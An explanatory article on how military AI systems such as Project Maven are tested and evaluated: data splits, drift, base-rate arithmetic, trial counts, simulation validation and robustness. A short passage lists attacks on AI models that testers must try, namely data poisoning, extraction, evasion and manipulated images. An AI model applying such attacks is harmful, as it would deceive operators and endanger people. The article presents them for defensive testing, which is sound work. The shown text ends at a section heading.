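# Testing, monitoring and secure decommissioning of military AI systems

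## Military AI systems, their life cycle, and why one test is not enough

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, sort surveillance imagery, plan operations and steer vehicles. Much of this work relies on machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a task from many examples instead of having developers write them. The result is a model, a program that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights, the numbers it has learned, determine its behaviour. An AI-enabled system is a weapon, vehicle or software tool in which at least one function depends on a trained model. Older AI, whose rules programmers wrote by hand, poses no special problem for testers. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, treats it as "just software".

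Testing a system means gathering evidence on what it does and judging that evidence against requirements. For a trained model, the evidence becomes outdated as developers replace the model, the surroundings change, the enemy reacts, commanders find new uses for the software, and operators' reliance on it grows or shrinks. The Pentagon's first AI chief concluded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that testing can no longer be a "one and done" hurdle before deployment.

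Nearly all the detailed public evidence concerns American software. Comparable field results for British, Chinese or other systems do not appear to be public. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed the white paper in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) after nearly two years of unofficial talks, but it covers good practice rather than the record of any particular system.

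### The parts of a system

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is the best-documented case of target recognition. Cameras on drones and satellites supply the images, and a vision model searches them for the kinds of object it learned from hand-labelled training data. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026). The model runs on host hardware, either a remote server or a processor inside the aircraft or weapon, where space and electrical power are scarce. Host software then shows the result to an operator. In Maven Smart System, the command platform that grew out of the project, a possible target appears inside a yellow box on live video, and a person confirms or rejects the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from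 the think tank CSIS.

Decision support is the step after recognition. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a chosen target by time, distance and fuel. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, answers analysts' questions and helps them develop courses of action. Much of the input to these components is the output of other models, so if one model mislabels a lorry, later components can use the wrong label as if it were correct.

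The operator is part of such a system and needs the skill for that role. In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force tested decision aids for matching platforms and weapons to targets in DASH-2, an exercise near Las Vegas, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A general involved in the exercise told Breaking Defense (2025) that the faulty plans were wrong in details, such as the right sensor for the weather, rather than absurd. It takes an expert to notice such errors.

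An autonomous vehicle also has to control its own movement. Its sensors include cameras, radar and instruments that measure its speed, position and heading. Models detect obstacles and choose a path. Host software converts that path into steering commands and controls whether the machine or a person is driving. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way of carrying out that task. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, recounts a test accident with an autonomous boat. While under tow, the boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode, went out of control, tipped the captain of the towing boat into the water and then turned towards the captain. Testing the vision model alone would not have caught this problem, because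 the trigger was a change of mode.

Any part of the system can spoil the result while the others work as before. The Department of Defense gives the example of a dirty camera lens. Its responsible-AI checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, therefore has teams confirm that they have tested the sensor, the datasets, the model and the environment, first separately and then in combination.

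### What people decide at each stage

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes the life of a model as a loop of training, use on new data, and retraining.

The loop begins with developers and users defining the problem, including the model's inputs and outputs and how to score its answers. The scoring rule deserves more attention than it tends to get, because it alone defines a good answer during training. If missing a missile launcher is worse than mistaking a farm truck for one, the rule has to penalize the miss more heavily, and a model tuned to find more launchers will generally raise more false alarms. Users also have to decide how they will use the system, against what, and with how much human checking.

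Developers then prepare the data. They choose the examples, correct or discard bad ones, check the labels, and keep a portion, typically 10 to 30%, out of training. A high score on this held-out portion does not show how the model will perform in unfamiliar conditions if the data is too similar to the training data. If the data is too different, the model fails and developers cannot tell why. The Department of Defense advises involving professional testers in the split.

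During training, developers adjust the model until its score on a separate set of examples stops improving. They can also accept worse average performance to improve the worst case, which is a serious choice for a weapon.

Developmental testing looks for faults and checks whether the system meets its specifications. After the model leaves the laboratory, testers run it in a digital simulation of the whole system, then on a rig with real hardware, and then in a prototype. If they trace a fault to the model, the team has to go back to the data while others in the programme want to move ahead. In operational testing, real users try the system in realistic conditions. Officials use this evidence to decide whether to field the system, who should get it first, and how large a drop in performance will require someone to intervene.

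Once the system is in service, its owner has to keep checking whether it performs well enough to justify using it. If it does not, the owner can retrain the model, restrict its use or withdraw it. A retrained version goes through the loop again. The National Academies' loop does not include retirement, but somebody still has to decide when to stop using a model, who loses access, and what happens to the data, the weights and the hardware.

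Air forces built their test organisations to test aircraft in sequence, with developmental test first, operational test second and no overlap between them. An aircraft that failed went back a step, and testing ended at the last milestone, full operational capability. The National Academies committee judged that this division had worked well for most weapons over 70 years but fails with AI, because a deployed model needs continuous maintenance and every round produces something new to evaluate. This raises costs, because test teams and tools that a programme would normally shed after fielding have to stay.

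### How far a test result reaches

Even on the day of the test, a result applies to fewer conditions for a trained model than for a conventional machine. Testers of aircraft or guns measure performance at chosen points and can fill in the gaps because they know from physics where behaviour is smooth and where it is not, such as near the speed of sound. Most machine learning has no such theory. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and the bad spots are scattered throughout the operating range rather than at its edge, where a tester would look for them. The Department of Defense concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers will typically need separate methods for average and worst-case performance.

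Conventional weapons also encounter conditions their testers never tried, but engineers can better predict how those weapons will respond than how an AI system will.

A system's performance can also fall because of drift, which is a change over time in its inputs or in how they relate to the right answers. Snow on a tank changes the inputs. If an enemy begins to carry rockets in civilian lorries, the lorries look the same but the right answer changes. The Department of Defense attributes drift to new missions, adversaries' responses and wider changes in the world, and elsewhere also lists frequent software updates as a cause. Detecting drift is a separate discipline that depends on recording the model's inputs and outputs in the field.

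### Unfamiliar conditions

The National Academies committee called it a certainty that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data. In a much-quoted early case from 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that worked well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The team then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", yet "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time" (Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, 2021).

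The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the change was hardly the "subtle tweak" that Defense One called it. The published account does not separate their effects or give the number of images. Simpson blamed the training data. The confidence figure is the more useful finding because it rules out an obvious remedy. An operator who kept only the high-confidence answers would probably have kept most of the wrong ones.

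The usual solution is to collect more data, but this is harder for armed forces than for carmakers. Pedestrians and streetlights are easy to photograph from every side, while pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers from unusual angles are scarce.

The best-known figures for Maven come from Bloomberg's reporting, relayed in *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. These figures support the claim that snow halved Maven's recognition rate. They are weaker evidence for how Maven compares with people, because York gives no human score for snow, which hides tanks from soldiers too. York also gives no false alarm rate, without which nobody can work out how far to trust a detection.

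Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked against dense jungle instead of dry, dusty earth, according to The Economist's account of Manson's book. The models had evidently learned something about the background along with the people. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was not suited to the country, the snow or the tanks. American staff gathered new satellite images and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight on the column of vehicles heading for Kyiv, Manson told Bateman. This worked well enough that by May the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing locations to Ukrainian forces, 267 of them on the busiest day, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. But the team had cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen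 for use in Ukraine, and the system still had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

Retraining can therefore restore performance, but only for a particular place and season. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the newest models adapt better to new conditions. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024, but its figures for 2026 measure speed. It says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. None of these accounts gives a recognition rate for the models used in that war.

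### When targets are rare

A test result can also stop being reliable even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. In the test images, one object in ten is a target, so about 84% of the objects it flags are targets. If it is then used in a sector where one object in a hundred is a target, that share falls to about 32%.

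| Per 10,000 objects | 10% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 180 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 84% | 32% |
| Share of all answers that are right | 97.7% | 98.0% |

In the test, 950 of 1,130 alarms (84%) were right. In the field, only 95 of 293 are, so an operator who learned from the test to trust the alarms will be wrong about two times in three. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alarms that are right is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). This share drops below one half when targets make up less than about 2% of what the sensor sees. To restore the 84% in the quieter sector, developers would have to cut the share of non-targets that the system flags by a factor of 11, from 2% to about 0.18%.

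Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of targets found. Accuracy, the figure the press reports most often, is the share of all answers that are right. In the last row of the table, accuracy rises slightly as the alarms become worthless, which suggests why it misleads. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

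This arithmetic may explain a conflict in Maven's early record. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays that, a week into its first combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, summarising Manson, says more than half of the early detections were wrong. Neither account explains how its figure was measured, so the 80% may have been too high. But both could be true, just as 98% of answers in the table are right but only 32% of alarms are.

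The Economist reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it was deployed in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections, regardless of how many tanks were there.

### Enemies, new uses and new versions

Enemy action differs from natural conditions such as snow because an enemy will look for a model's weak points. A test on a representative sample of images estimates the model's average performance, but that average stops being a guide once an opponent discovers where the model fails and arranges more such encounters. Because a trained model's weak spots are scattered through its operating range, an opponent has a good chance of finding some that the testers missed. The Department of Defense also warns that adversaries may attack the model itself by tampering with its training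 data, or by sending it many queries and inferring sensitive information from the answers. Results from a test with no live opponent are therefore closer to an upper limit on wartime performance than an estimate of it.

When software works, people find new uses for it. Kraus writes that Maven began with drone video, but by 2018 it was running at more than 60 sites and also analysing text, photographs, and footage from security cameras and blimps. By 2020, the 18th Airborne Corps was testing how it could help with targeting. An error that wastes a minute of an analyst's time in the original use can kill people in the later one, even though the error rate is the same. Pentagon rules address this in principle by requiring officials to accredit models and their data for a specific intended use, and a result does not carry over to another use by default.

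A model's skill also does not always carry over to a new platform. Engineers adapted Maven algorithms that had looked for objects such as tanks in satellite images to recognise Chinese warships from on board a drone. After the engineers fed in a huge amount of data from the region, the algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer. But the effort "fell flat to some extent", Manson told Bateman in March 2026, and automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones. The trouble came partly from fitting the software to many different aircraft and partly from late delivery and infighting, so it is hard to tell how much the model itself was at fault. The episode is still good evidence that a record on one platform does not predict results on another.

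Updates can also make earlier test results out of date, though less obviously. A new version of the model may be better overall but worse at something the old one did well, so a change calls for new tests. The model can also stay the same while the software or hardware around it changes. The Department of Defense notes that either change may require developers to retrain the model, and that several AI components that work together may need joint training. Some systems keep learning in service, which the National Academies committee found "particularly vexing" for testers because the system they are testing keeps changing.

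Commercial and political decisions can force a change of version too. Google did not renew its Maven contract after its employees protested in 2018. Another company maintained Google's algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, whose model Claude had supplied the language functions of Maven Smart System. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from products for Pentagon work. Palantir, the system's main builder, maintains that its software can run with many different models. Even if other models can be connected, they differ from Claude, and what users had learned about Claude's errors would not hold for a replacement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, conceded in remarks quoted by CSIS that it "wasn't like I could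 just turn on a few other models that easily".

### The people at the screen

Testing an AI-enabled system with its operators measures the system and operators together. The operators change after the test, even if nothing else does. The National Academies committee expects a machine to do more of the work as its users gain confidence in it, so that the division of labour shifts continuously.

The quieter sector shows how much the team's accuracy can depend on its operators. The detector there raises 293 alarms, of which 198 are false. If the operators pass every genuine target and catch 90% of the false alarms during the test, about 20 false alarms get through beside the 95 true ones, and 83% of what the team passes on is right. If they later catch only half of the false alarms, 99 get through and the figure drops to 49%, even though a test of the model alone would give the same result as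 before.

Operators can rely on an AI system too little or too much. In Somalia in 2017, special operators found the first Maven software useless and disconnected it, though they later found that it sometimes helped. Nearer the other extreme, Kraus relates that an officer told Manson of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, known as automation bias, is older than machine learning and played a part when Patriot air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. But an officer may also approve quickly because the detections are good. To distinguish the two, testers have to insert known errors among the detections and count how many the officer accepts.

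Observers disagree about whether Maven Smart System weakens human checks on targeting decisions. CSIS holds that it can speed up these decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but this assessment rests largely on official demonstrations, company documents and industry sources, and gives no error rates. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson, who interviewed many of the users, believes that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding, but interviews cannot provide an error rate either. There are figures for the system's pace, however. With language models in the system, its capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every seventeen seconds around the clock.

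## Testing before deployment

Testers of an AI-enabled system must balance the number of conditions they examine against how accurately they examine each one. A simulation can run a model through millions of missions, but only because it simplifies the world. A live exercise with a real crew is much more realistic, but it costs a lot and may yield only a few dozen results. Test teams therefore start with cheap tests of single parts, work up to expensive tests of the whole system, and use the early results to choose conditions for the later ones.

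The binding American document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. Two guidebooks from 2025 advise developmental testers. One covers AI-enabled systems in general, and the other, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that move and act on their own. Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to every defence project that includes AI and lets each project choose the order of the steps.

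The American manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It therefore does not cover a program that learned to fly in a simulator this way, or agents built on language models, which need their own tests.

### The data and the model alone

Testers first check the trained model on its own, without a vehicle or weapon. They give it stored examples, such as labelled images, and compare its outputs with the ground truth (the independently established correct answers).

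Under the Department of Defense's manual, a programme keeps four sets of data. Developers fit the model to the training data and tune its settings on the validation data. Developers and testers share the test data so that both score the finished model in the same way. The testers do not share the independent test data with the developers. This last set may not repeat any example from the others, and it must include conditions unlike those in training and allow for erroneous inputs.

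Secrecy matters because developers who see their scores will keep the changes that raise them. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 400 images. Chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 93%, and the team will report an improvement that does not exist. That version would score about 90% on new images.

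JSP 936 requires projects to keep three sets of data apart. Developers use the training and test data, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model independently. The British and American terms are easy to confuse, because British verification data serves the same purpose as American independent test data, whereas American validation data is used only for tuning. The British rule is also less strict, because the Ministry of Defence only recommends, "where possible", that projects collect the verification data separately from the training data. A team that instead splits one summer's photographs at random would keep the sets apart but could not tell how the model performs in snow. According to the European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks*, developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets.

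The scores at this stage include accuracy, precision and recall. When a model sorts objects into several classes, its overall score depends on how testers average the results. Suppose a test set holds 900 lorries and 100 missile launchers, and the model finds 95% of the lorries but only 40% of the launchers. Counting every object equally gives a recall of 89.5%. Averaging the recall for the two classes gives 67.5%, which suggests a problem, but testers need the separate figures to see that the model misses most launchers.

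Testers learn more if they can look inside the model. Under the American manual, test organisations work with programme managers to ensure that contracts give access to the training data, the model's design and its weights. When the government cannot query the model separately from the product that contains it, the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises testing the whole product for faults typical of machine learning, such as large changes in output caused by small changes in input.

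Tests of the model alone use few enough resources to be repeated for every version. They can show that a model is unfit for deployment but not that it is fit, because stored examples do not reproduce late data, failing sensors or tired operators. A test score applies only to the weights that were tested, because training involves chance and a second run on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently.

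### The model inside the system

Testers next install the model on the kind of processor it will use in service and connect it to the sensors, the other models and the host software. They check whether its outputs still match those from the laboratory. The outputs may differ because engineers often have to compress a model to fit a small processor, and compression alters its calculations.

They also measure timing. If a target moves at 20 metres per second and the system takes half a second to report it, the target is already ten metres from the reported position. A test on stored images would score that detection as correct.

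Testers also have to measure the accuracy of the whole chain of components. If a detector, a tracker and a classifier are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right at once only 86% of the time. In practice the errors are seldom independent, since the same fog affects every component that relies on the camera. Multiplying the separate scores can therefore overstate or understate the chain's accuracy. The American manual requires evaluation of the model together with the other components and the people who use it.

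In some integration tests, testers deliberately cut the network, exhaust the memory or send invalid data, then check whether the system recovers, falls back to a simpler mode or stops safely. They can repeat these tests automatically after every change to the code.

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification instead of trials to check the ordinary code around the model. This method proves mathematically that a program obeys a stated rule in every state it can reach. The rule might be that a boat under tow never enters autonomous mode. Formal verification takes a lot of effort for large programs, and it helps less with the model itself, whose behaviour may depend more on its training data than on the algorithm engineers could analyse.

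JSP 936 requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the system in which they demonstrate performance and the final operational system. The rule also applies when a team moves a model to another system with different hardware or inputs. Even a test on the final hardware shows only that the parts work together on a bench, because some behaviour emerges only when the complete system operates in a complicated environment.

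### Simulation

A simulation needs a digital version of the vehicle, its sensors, its surroundings and any enemy. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software on artificial sensor data. Testers count completed missions, collisions and broken rules, and can look up what data the software received before each failure.

Simulations differ in which people and equipment are real. In a constructive simulation, all of them are simulated, so it can run faster than real time and, according to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, cover trillions of scenarios. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, so it can run only as fast as they can work. Testers can also combine simulation with live equipment, for example by flying a real aircraft over an empty range while its computer receives signals from simulated missile batteries.

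Some decision software works properly only in real time, so running it faster can change the behaviour that testers want to observe.

Simulation also lets testers stage situations that would be too dangerous or expensive to create in reality. The best-known military example is the testing of the F-35 fighter, though it does not concern AI. In a report on the aircraft's initial operational test, completed in early 2024, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E) said adequate testing was possible because of the Joint Simulation Environment, which could present realistic scenarios with dense threats.

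A simulator can reveal many failures, but not those that depend on conditions its builders left out. For example, if it doesn't simulate low sun shining into the camera, more runs will not reveal a fault that low sun causes.

### Live trials

In a live developmental trial, the real machine moves through a closed range while the test team controls what it encounters. Testers record the same measures as in simulation so that they can compare the results. They also record physical effects such as vibration, glare and lost radio contact.

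Testers can try the software on surrogate platforms before putting it in its final vehicle. The autonomy guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to a small drone such as the TigerShark, then to a modified fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. Testers already know well how each surrogate behaves, so if something goes wrong, they can more easily tell whether the fault lies in the software or the aircraft. The operational aircraft may still handle differently, so success on a surrogate does not guarantee success on the final platform.

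Live trials provide the best evidence of how a system behaves physically, but they cover the narrowest range of conditions. Safety rules exclude some of the situations that matter most, and trials may repeatedly expose the model to the same few hills and buildings. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety policies to uncrewed machines, whose failure carries different risks to human life. That would allow more trials, though people on the ground and in nearby aircraft would still need protection.

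Testers should use the results of the earlier stages to choose the conditions for live trials. They learn little from a trial that the machine will obviously pass or fail, so they look for conditions near the limit of what it can do. If a live result contradicts the simulation, the cause is usually a flawed assumption in the simulator. The team then corrects the assumption and repeats the affected runs before going on.

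### Operational tests with real crews

In an operational test, the users ideally face people playing an enemy. Testers judge whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the system (effectiveness) and, among other things, whether troops can operate and maintain it (suitability). The officials who approve a system and the lawyers who review it depend heavily on this evidence.

Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers measure how often the system does its assigned tasks, how often it does something unintended, and how quickly it responds. They also examine whether users can predict its actions, including when it passes the limits of its expected performance, and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. They evaluate the instructions that come with the system as well.

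Testers can measure how well an operator predicts a vehicle's behavior by pausing a simulated mission and asking where the vehicle is, what it is doing and what it will do next. These questions correspond to the three parts of situational awareness in the autonomy guidebook: perceiving the situation, understanding it and predicting how it will develop. An operator who answers the first question correctly but the last one wrongly may seem competent until they have to intervene.

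The right test depends on the operator's role. If the machine recommends and a person decides, testers focus on whether the screen gives that person enough information to disagree. If the machine acts while a person supervises, they check whether it detects its own anomalies, whether the alert reaches the supervisor and whether the supervisor responds well. A machine that acts without supervision has to stay within its commander's intent, and testing it requires more realistic and changeable scenarios.

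A useful trial of people and machine together also needs a comparison in which the same or similar crews do the same task without the machine. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the machine helped. The baseline is also valuable under JSP 936, because a project may argue that its AI carries no greater specific risk than the technology or human decision-making it replaces. To support that argument for a route planner, someone has to measure how often human planners make mistakes.

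Operational tests resemble war more than other tests do, but they still take place in peacetime. Crews know they are taking part in a test, role-players cannot do everything a real enemy would, and the exercise ends after days or weeks. Rare failures will usually not occur during the test.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its missions and each mission is independent of the others. The chance that it completes *n* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* clean trials, testers can reject, at the 95% confidence level, every failure rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot reject solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so it is

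*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A system that fails one time in four could still complete ten test flights without a failure, so a film of ten perfect flights is weak evidence of reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. At two flights a day, 2,995 trials would take more than four years.

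These numbers apply to one set of conditions. If a system has to work in 20 distinct conditions, such as five kinds of weather over four kinds of terrain, testers need 299 trials without a failure in each, or 5,980 in total, to show a failure rate below 1% in every condition. Each of the 20 conclusions has a 5% risk of error. A tester who wants 95% confidence in all of them at once needs 597 trials per condition, or 11,940 in total. The autonomy guidebook puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, background, threats and friendly forces in the billions to trillions.

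Good systems can also fail this test. One that fails in 0.5% of missions, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure requires 473 trials to support the same conclusion, and allowing two requires 628. Testers have to choose the allowance beforehand, because continuing until the results look acceptable would make the confidence level meaningless.

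The assumption that trials are independent is the one that fails most easily. Suppose a camera records 3,000 frames during ten passes over a target, and the model is right on every frame. If glare that caused an error on one frame would have caused errors throughout the pass, the tester has only ten trials, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%. Treating the frames as 3,000 independent trials would give a bound of 0.1%. Repeating an identical scenario in a simulator with no random element also adds no evidence.

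The same formula sets the size of a test for automation bias. To show that operators accept fewer than one in ten of the machine's errors, testers need to present 29 errors and see the operators catch all 29. A model that errs on 2% of its outputs will need about 1,450 outputs to produce that many. Testers can plant extra errors to save time, but operators who see one every few minutes will probably check more carefully than they would in service. Testing only one crew would also mostly measure that crew's habits.

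The American manual sets no minimum number of trials. Test organisations decide what is adequate, and the suggested measures include how closely the test data resemble the training data and the real operating environment. JSP 936 calls for evidence on how much of the intended operating environment the tests covered, but it also gives no figure. This flexibility suits the variety of systems, but it lets a programme short of time call a small test adequate.

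### Getting more from each trial

Designed experiments vary several conditions at once according to a plan. Take three factors with two settings each: day or night, clear weather or snow, and near or far. Testing every combination takes eight runs. Four runs can include every pair of settings:

- day, clear, near
- day, snow, far
- night, clear, far
- night, snow, near

Ten such factors have 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions. Engineers call this approach combinatorial testing, and the American manual includes it among its methods. The four runs above would expose a fault that always appears in snow at night, but would miss one that appears only in snow, at night and at long range. Estimating failure rates precisely still requires repeated runs.

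Designed experiments also get more information from each run. In a balanced plan of 80 runs, 40 take place by day and 40 by night, and the same 80 are split equally between clear weather and snow. Testing the two factors in separate experiments of the same size would take 160 runs. The saving is greatest if the effects are additive, meaning that snow does about as much harm by night as by day. This may not hold for a trained model with weak spots scattered through its operating range, so testers have to check before they pool results.

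Adaptive sampling uses each result to choose the next run. Suppose a detector works at close range and fails somewhere before ten kilometres. Finding the limit to within ten metres would take about 1,000 evenly spaced runs. A tester who starts in the middle and halves the remaining interval each time needs ten. Halving works if there is a single limit and chance plays little part in the result. With several factors and noisy results, software can search in a similar way for conditions where performance changes quickly, and testers can then try the live machine in them.

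Software that searches for conditions in which a system fails is effective at finding failures, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they will occur. Because the search favors those conditions, a system that fails in half the test runs won't necessarily fail in half its missions. To estimate a realistic failure rate, testers have to know how often each condition occurs in service.

When testers know which rare situations could cause failures, staging those situations can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a civilian car crosses in front of a driverless lorry in one mission in 1,000. Showing through ordinary missions that these crossings cause a failure in fewer than one mission in 100,000 would take about 300,000 missions without such a failure. Testers could instead stage the crossing 299 times. If the lorry handles every one, its failure rate in crossings is below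 1%. Since crossings occur in one mission in 1,000, they would then cause a failure in fewer than one mission in 100,000. This result holds only while crossings remain that rare, and an enemy who learns of the weakness can make them common.

Testers can also accept weaker evidence about the model if a simpler program monitors it on board and overrides unsafe decisions. They must then show that the monitor works, which is easier if it enforces a minimum altitude or a boundary on a map. A simple monitor cannot check whether a lorry is carrying rockets, because the system needs a trained model to judge that.

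### Testing the simulator

Simulation offers the largest reduction in live trials. If 200 failure-free simulated missions counted as much as 200 live ones, testers would need only 99 live trials to reach 299. Testers have to use live data to determine whether the simulator is accurate enough to justify that weight.

Suppose a simulator reports no failures in five million runs. Testers then fly 30 live missions, drawn from the same range of conditions, and the simulator correctly predicts that each will succeed. By the formula above, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 9.5% of missions. Those missions could be real failures, so the team cannot use these results alone to claim a failure rate below 9.5%, however many simulated runs it adds.

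Aerodynamic theory can help close this gap for a wing, but engineers have no comparable theory for a trained model. The model may rely on details of texture or timing that people do not notice and that the simulator's builders saw no reason to reproduce. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, existing methods cannot validate a simulator where live data are absent and behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Simulators are often built to test those very conditions, such as an attack by many sophisticated weapons at once.

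To validate a simulator, testers compare the spread of results as well as the average, since a simulator can predict the mean miss distance correctly but fail to predict occasional large misses. They also check the timing of sensor signals and, where they can, run the actual software. Simulation programs may represent rotation in space differently, which causes problems when engineers connect them.

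Artificial training and test images need similar scrutiny. One method is principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset. If it gives very different results for real and artificial images, something is probably wrong with the artificial ones. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, because the model may depend on a minor pattern. For the same reason, JSP 936 advises projects to validate artificial data from the AI's point of view, not just a human observer's.

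When the American guidebook on AI-enabled systems appeared in February 2025, Pentagon policy already required validation of models and their data, but there were no published procedures for doing this with machine-learning models. CNAS recommends that the Pentagon supply testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. A shared tool would justify more thorough validation, but an error in it would affect every programme that used it.

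### Robustness and attack

A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs change. To measure this, testers take inputs that the model handles correctly and alter them by known amounts, for example by adding blur or noise or removing one sensor's data. They then plot performance against the size of the change. A sudden collapse in performance is more dangerous than a gradual decline because it gives operators less warning, especially if the model's confidence scores stay high.

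Some tests don't require testers to know the correct outputs in advance. In differential testing, testers give the same input to two similar programs and investigate where the outputs differ. This avoids the work of labelling test data, but it misses errors that both programs share, and models trained on the same data may share many. In fuzz testing, testers send a program random and unexpected inputs to expose crashes and security holes.

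In adversarial testing, a person or program deliberately tries to make the system fail. The Department of Defense's manual requires live-fire testers to include four kinds of attack on AI: data poisoning, interrogation, extraction of information, and evasion, which deceives the finished system into producing a wrong result. Testers should record how much access and effort each attack took and how it affected the mission, because a deception that requires full access to the model's weights poses a smaller threat than one that requires only a tarpaulin.

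A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the result depends on the attackers' skill, time and assumptions about the enemy. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from the British government laboratory Dstl, says that testers who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough". The rare-failure formula does not help interpret failed attacks, because an enemy does not choose missions at random.

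When separate teams test a system, some attacks can go unexamined. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that passes two separate reviews. Security specialists look for familiar software vulnerabilities but do not try manipulated images. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that such an image could make the robot perform a dangerous manoeuvre. This gap is plausible wherever separate teams work from separate checklists. Kapusta and colleagues, some of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose a single structured argument that brings the evidence together.

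JSP 936 requires projects to demonstrate a system's performance across its operational design domain, the set of conditions engineers designed it for, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases. Projects must also demonstrate safe behaviour outside that domain, which is harder because the possible conditions are unlimited and a project can test only a sample of them. The directive forbids the use of AI if the remaining uncertainty is too great for the application. The ministry calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

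### A published trial and its missing results

Published results from military tests of autonomous systems are scarce. In 2023, Bowers and Thomas described one of the more informative cases, the preparations for flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook summarises their findings.

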